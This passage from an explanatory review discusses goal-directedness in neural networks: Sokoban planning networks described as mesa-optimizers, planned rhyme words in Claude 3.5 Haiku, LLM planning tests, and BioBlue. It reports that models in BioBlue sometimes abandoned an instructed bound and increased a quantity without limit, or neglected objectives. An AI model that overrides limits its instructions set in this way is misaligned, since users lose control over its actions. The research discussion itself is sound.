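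A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network used this information, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a longer one. They then edited the activations to represent "never" along the short route and a move onto the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels the network solved by the long route, with random edits of the same size for comparison.

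| Layer edited | Player's route, real edit | Player's route, random edit | Box's route, real edit | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

So the network forms plans and acts on them. The experiment provides less evidence about its goal, because the edits changed the route but not the destination.

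Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a similar network in enough detail to read its plans without probes. The network has 96 *channels*, each holding one number per square, and they found that 59 of them hold paths. Erasing what those 59 had carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37.

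Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out how the paths grow. If a channel represents a box moving right from one square, certain weights add the same move to the next square along. Other weights extend paths backward from the targets. A wall contributes a negative number, which spreads back along the path and removes it. If two paths for the same box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Using this explanation, they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4 and got the network to solve a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

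During training, each step reduced the reward by 0.1, so shorter solutions received a higher reward. The finding by Taufeeque and colleagues most relevant to the two kinds of goal is that the strength of a path in the channels does not reflect this penalty. The network tends to choose the first path it completes, which is usually the shorter one because it takes fewer rounds of calculation to connect a box to a target. The researchers used this tendency to make the network take the longer of two paths.

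The network was therefore trained to maximize a quantity, but its planning resembles the pursuit of an achievement goal, with a search that happens to find short plans first. Path length still plays some part, however, because the network also estimates its future reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably does so by counting the squares on its planned paths.

They call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a term that Hubinger and others introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. The term fits the network's search. But the board it receives at every step already marks the target squares, so the network learned only how to treat them. The game also ends the level once every box is in place, so the network never has to decide when to stop.

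### A word chosen before the line

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text, so they might seem to have no use for a goal several words ahead. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, initially guessed that Claude wrote rhyming verse one word at a time without much forethought. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Claude model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

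To trace where the last word came from, the researchers built a second model that imitates the first with 30 million *features*, signals that often correspond to a recognizable idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Interventions on the original model supported this account. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, the line ended in "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", and in "jaguar" when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme. When they suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" from another poem, the predicted last word also changed, but only if they intervened at the line break.

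Lindsey and colleagues report that the model also uses the planned word in composing the rest of the line. This is the closest any of these networks comes to having a goal slot. The condition "the line ends in *rabbit*" is present before the model writes the words that lead up to it, and replacing *rabbit* with another word changes the ending. But the condition lasts for one line and serves the user's request, so it is a subgoal and not evidence that the model has lasting goals of its own.

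"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports planned words in about half of the poems the researchers examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the method may have missed the planning. The researchers also say the method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Planning problems and a useless key

Tests of planning usually measure only whether a model finds a valid plan. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave three language models problems written in a notation descended from STRIPS. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a conventional planner that uses landmarks. All three models did worse when the researchers replaced the names of objects and actions with meaningless ones, though the drop was smaller than earlier studies had found for older models. Results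 like these are evidence of planning skill, but they don't show that a model has any goal apart from the one given in the prompt.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to test both whether an agent pursues a goal and how skilled it is. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to move through a grid to a goal square. It chose worse moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. But rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was pursuing the goal rather than following habits tied to particular layouts.

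Then they added a key, and the model's behavior looked less consistent.

| Grid | Was the key useful? | Runs that reached the goal (%) | Runs that picked up the key (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| No door | No | 98.9 | 17.0 |
| Two equally short paths, key on one of them | No | 71.4 | 67.3 |

On the grid with the locked door, getting the key was a landmark, and the model treated it as one. STRIPS would not have made getting the key a subgoal on the other two grids, because no precondition required it. On the grid with no door, three quarters of the model's mistaken moves took it toward the key. On the grid with two paths, the model reached the goal in 75.5 percent of runs with the key removed, and slightly less often with the key present. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its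 behavior combined pursuit of the goal in the prompt with a habit of the kind that reductionists describe, which looked like a second goal.

They also used a probe to recover a blurred map of the grid from inside the model. Even on the largest grids, the probe's best estimate of the goal's location was off by less than two squares on average. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have come from an inaccurate internal map. After the model had reasoned about the problem, a second kind of probe predicted the next move correctly in 66.5 percent of cases. It predicted exact five-move plans in at most about 7 percent of cases, compared with about 0.1 percent by chance.

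The causal evidence is much weaker than for Sokoban. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a grid with the goal or the agent in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in every layer at once and at certain positions in the text. They had found information about the goal, but no part they could adjust to redirect the model.

### Told to keep a level steady

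In all these tasks, the model could reach the goal and stop. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) gave language models goals that they had to maintain, such as keeping a quantity near a target level, as a body regulates its temperature. The models often did this correctly for many steps, but sometimes then began to increase the quantity without limit. In tasks with several objectives, they sometimes pursued one and neglected the others.

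This result matters for proposals to make AI systems safe by giving them bounded tasks. The instructions set a bound and the models had shown that they could stay within it, but they later stopped doing so. The drift does not prove that they had a hidden maximizing objective, because a language model's input includes its own earlier actions, and a few increases in a row might lead it to continue the pattern. A maximizer and a system that repeats itself could produce the same record of behavior, and telling them apart would require the kind of internal evidence that exists for the Sokoban networks.

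### Can a flexible mind have one fixed goal?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that a single rigid goal is incompatible with flexible intelligence. He relies on a broader version of the frame problem than Green's, in which no agent can examine every sequence of events that might matter. Living things cope because evolution has given them many partly conflicting values, which direct their attention to what is relevant before they reason. Language models absorb such values from human writing.

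According to Heylighen, an AI that judged everything by the number of paperclips would lose these filters. If it tried to eliminate every obstacle to production, it might replace wood with metal because of termites, then have to deal with rust, and so on without end. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* claims that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Heylighen concludes that the thesis doesn't apply to language models.

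One reply is that Bostrom's thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. A finding that training on human writing tends to produce humanlike values would give us reason to expect such values in language models, but it would not refute the thesis. The argument also conflates generating candidates with testing them, which Newell and Simon treated as separate tasks. Heylighen uses the example of chess, which has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves. Chess programs have the single goal of winning, and they have beaten the best human players for decades while examining only a tiny fraction of those sequences.

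Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed world, and he accepts that computing power helps a great deal with well-structured problems. The disagreement is then about whether filters that work in the open world can serve any goal, good or bad. Part of his paper suggests that they can serve bad ones. He warns that people may ask a language model to write a blackmail note or find a way to break into a computer system, so developers have to train models to refuse. This training would be unnecessary if knowing how to do these things always came with the values that rule them out.

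His account of how language models choose intermediate steps is more convincing. He argues that they pick steps that seem plausible in context, whether or not the final goal requires them. The useless key fits this well, since going for a key is plausible in a game. He also expects the many values in human writing to keep one another in check, but the models that Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested had learned from such writing too, and they still sometimes let one quantity grow without limit.
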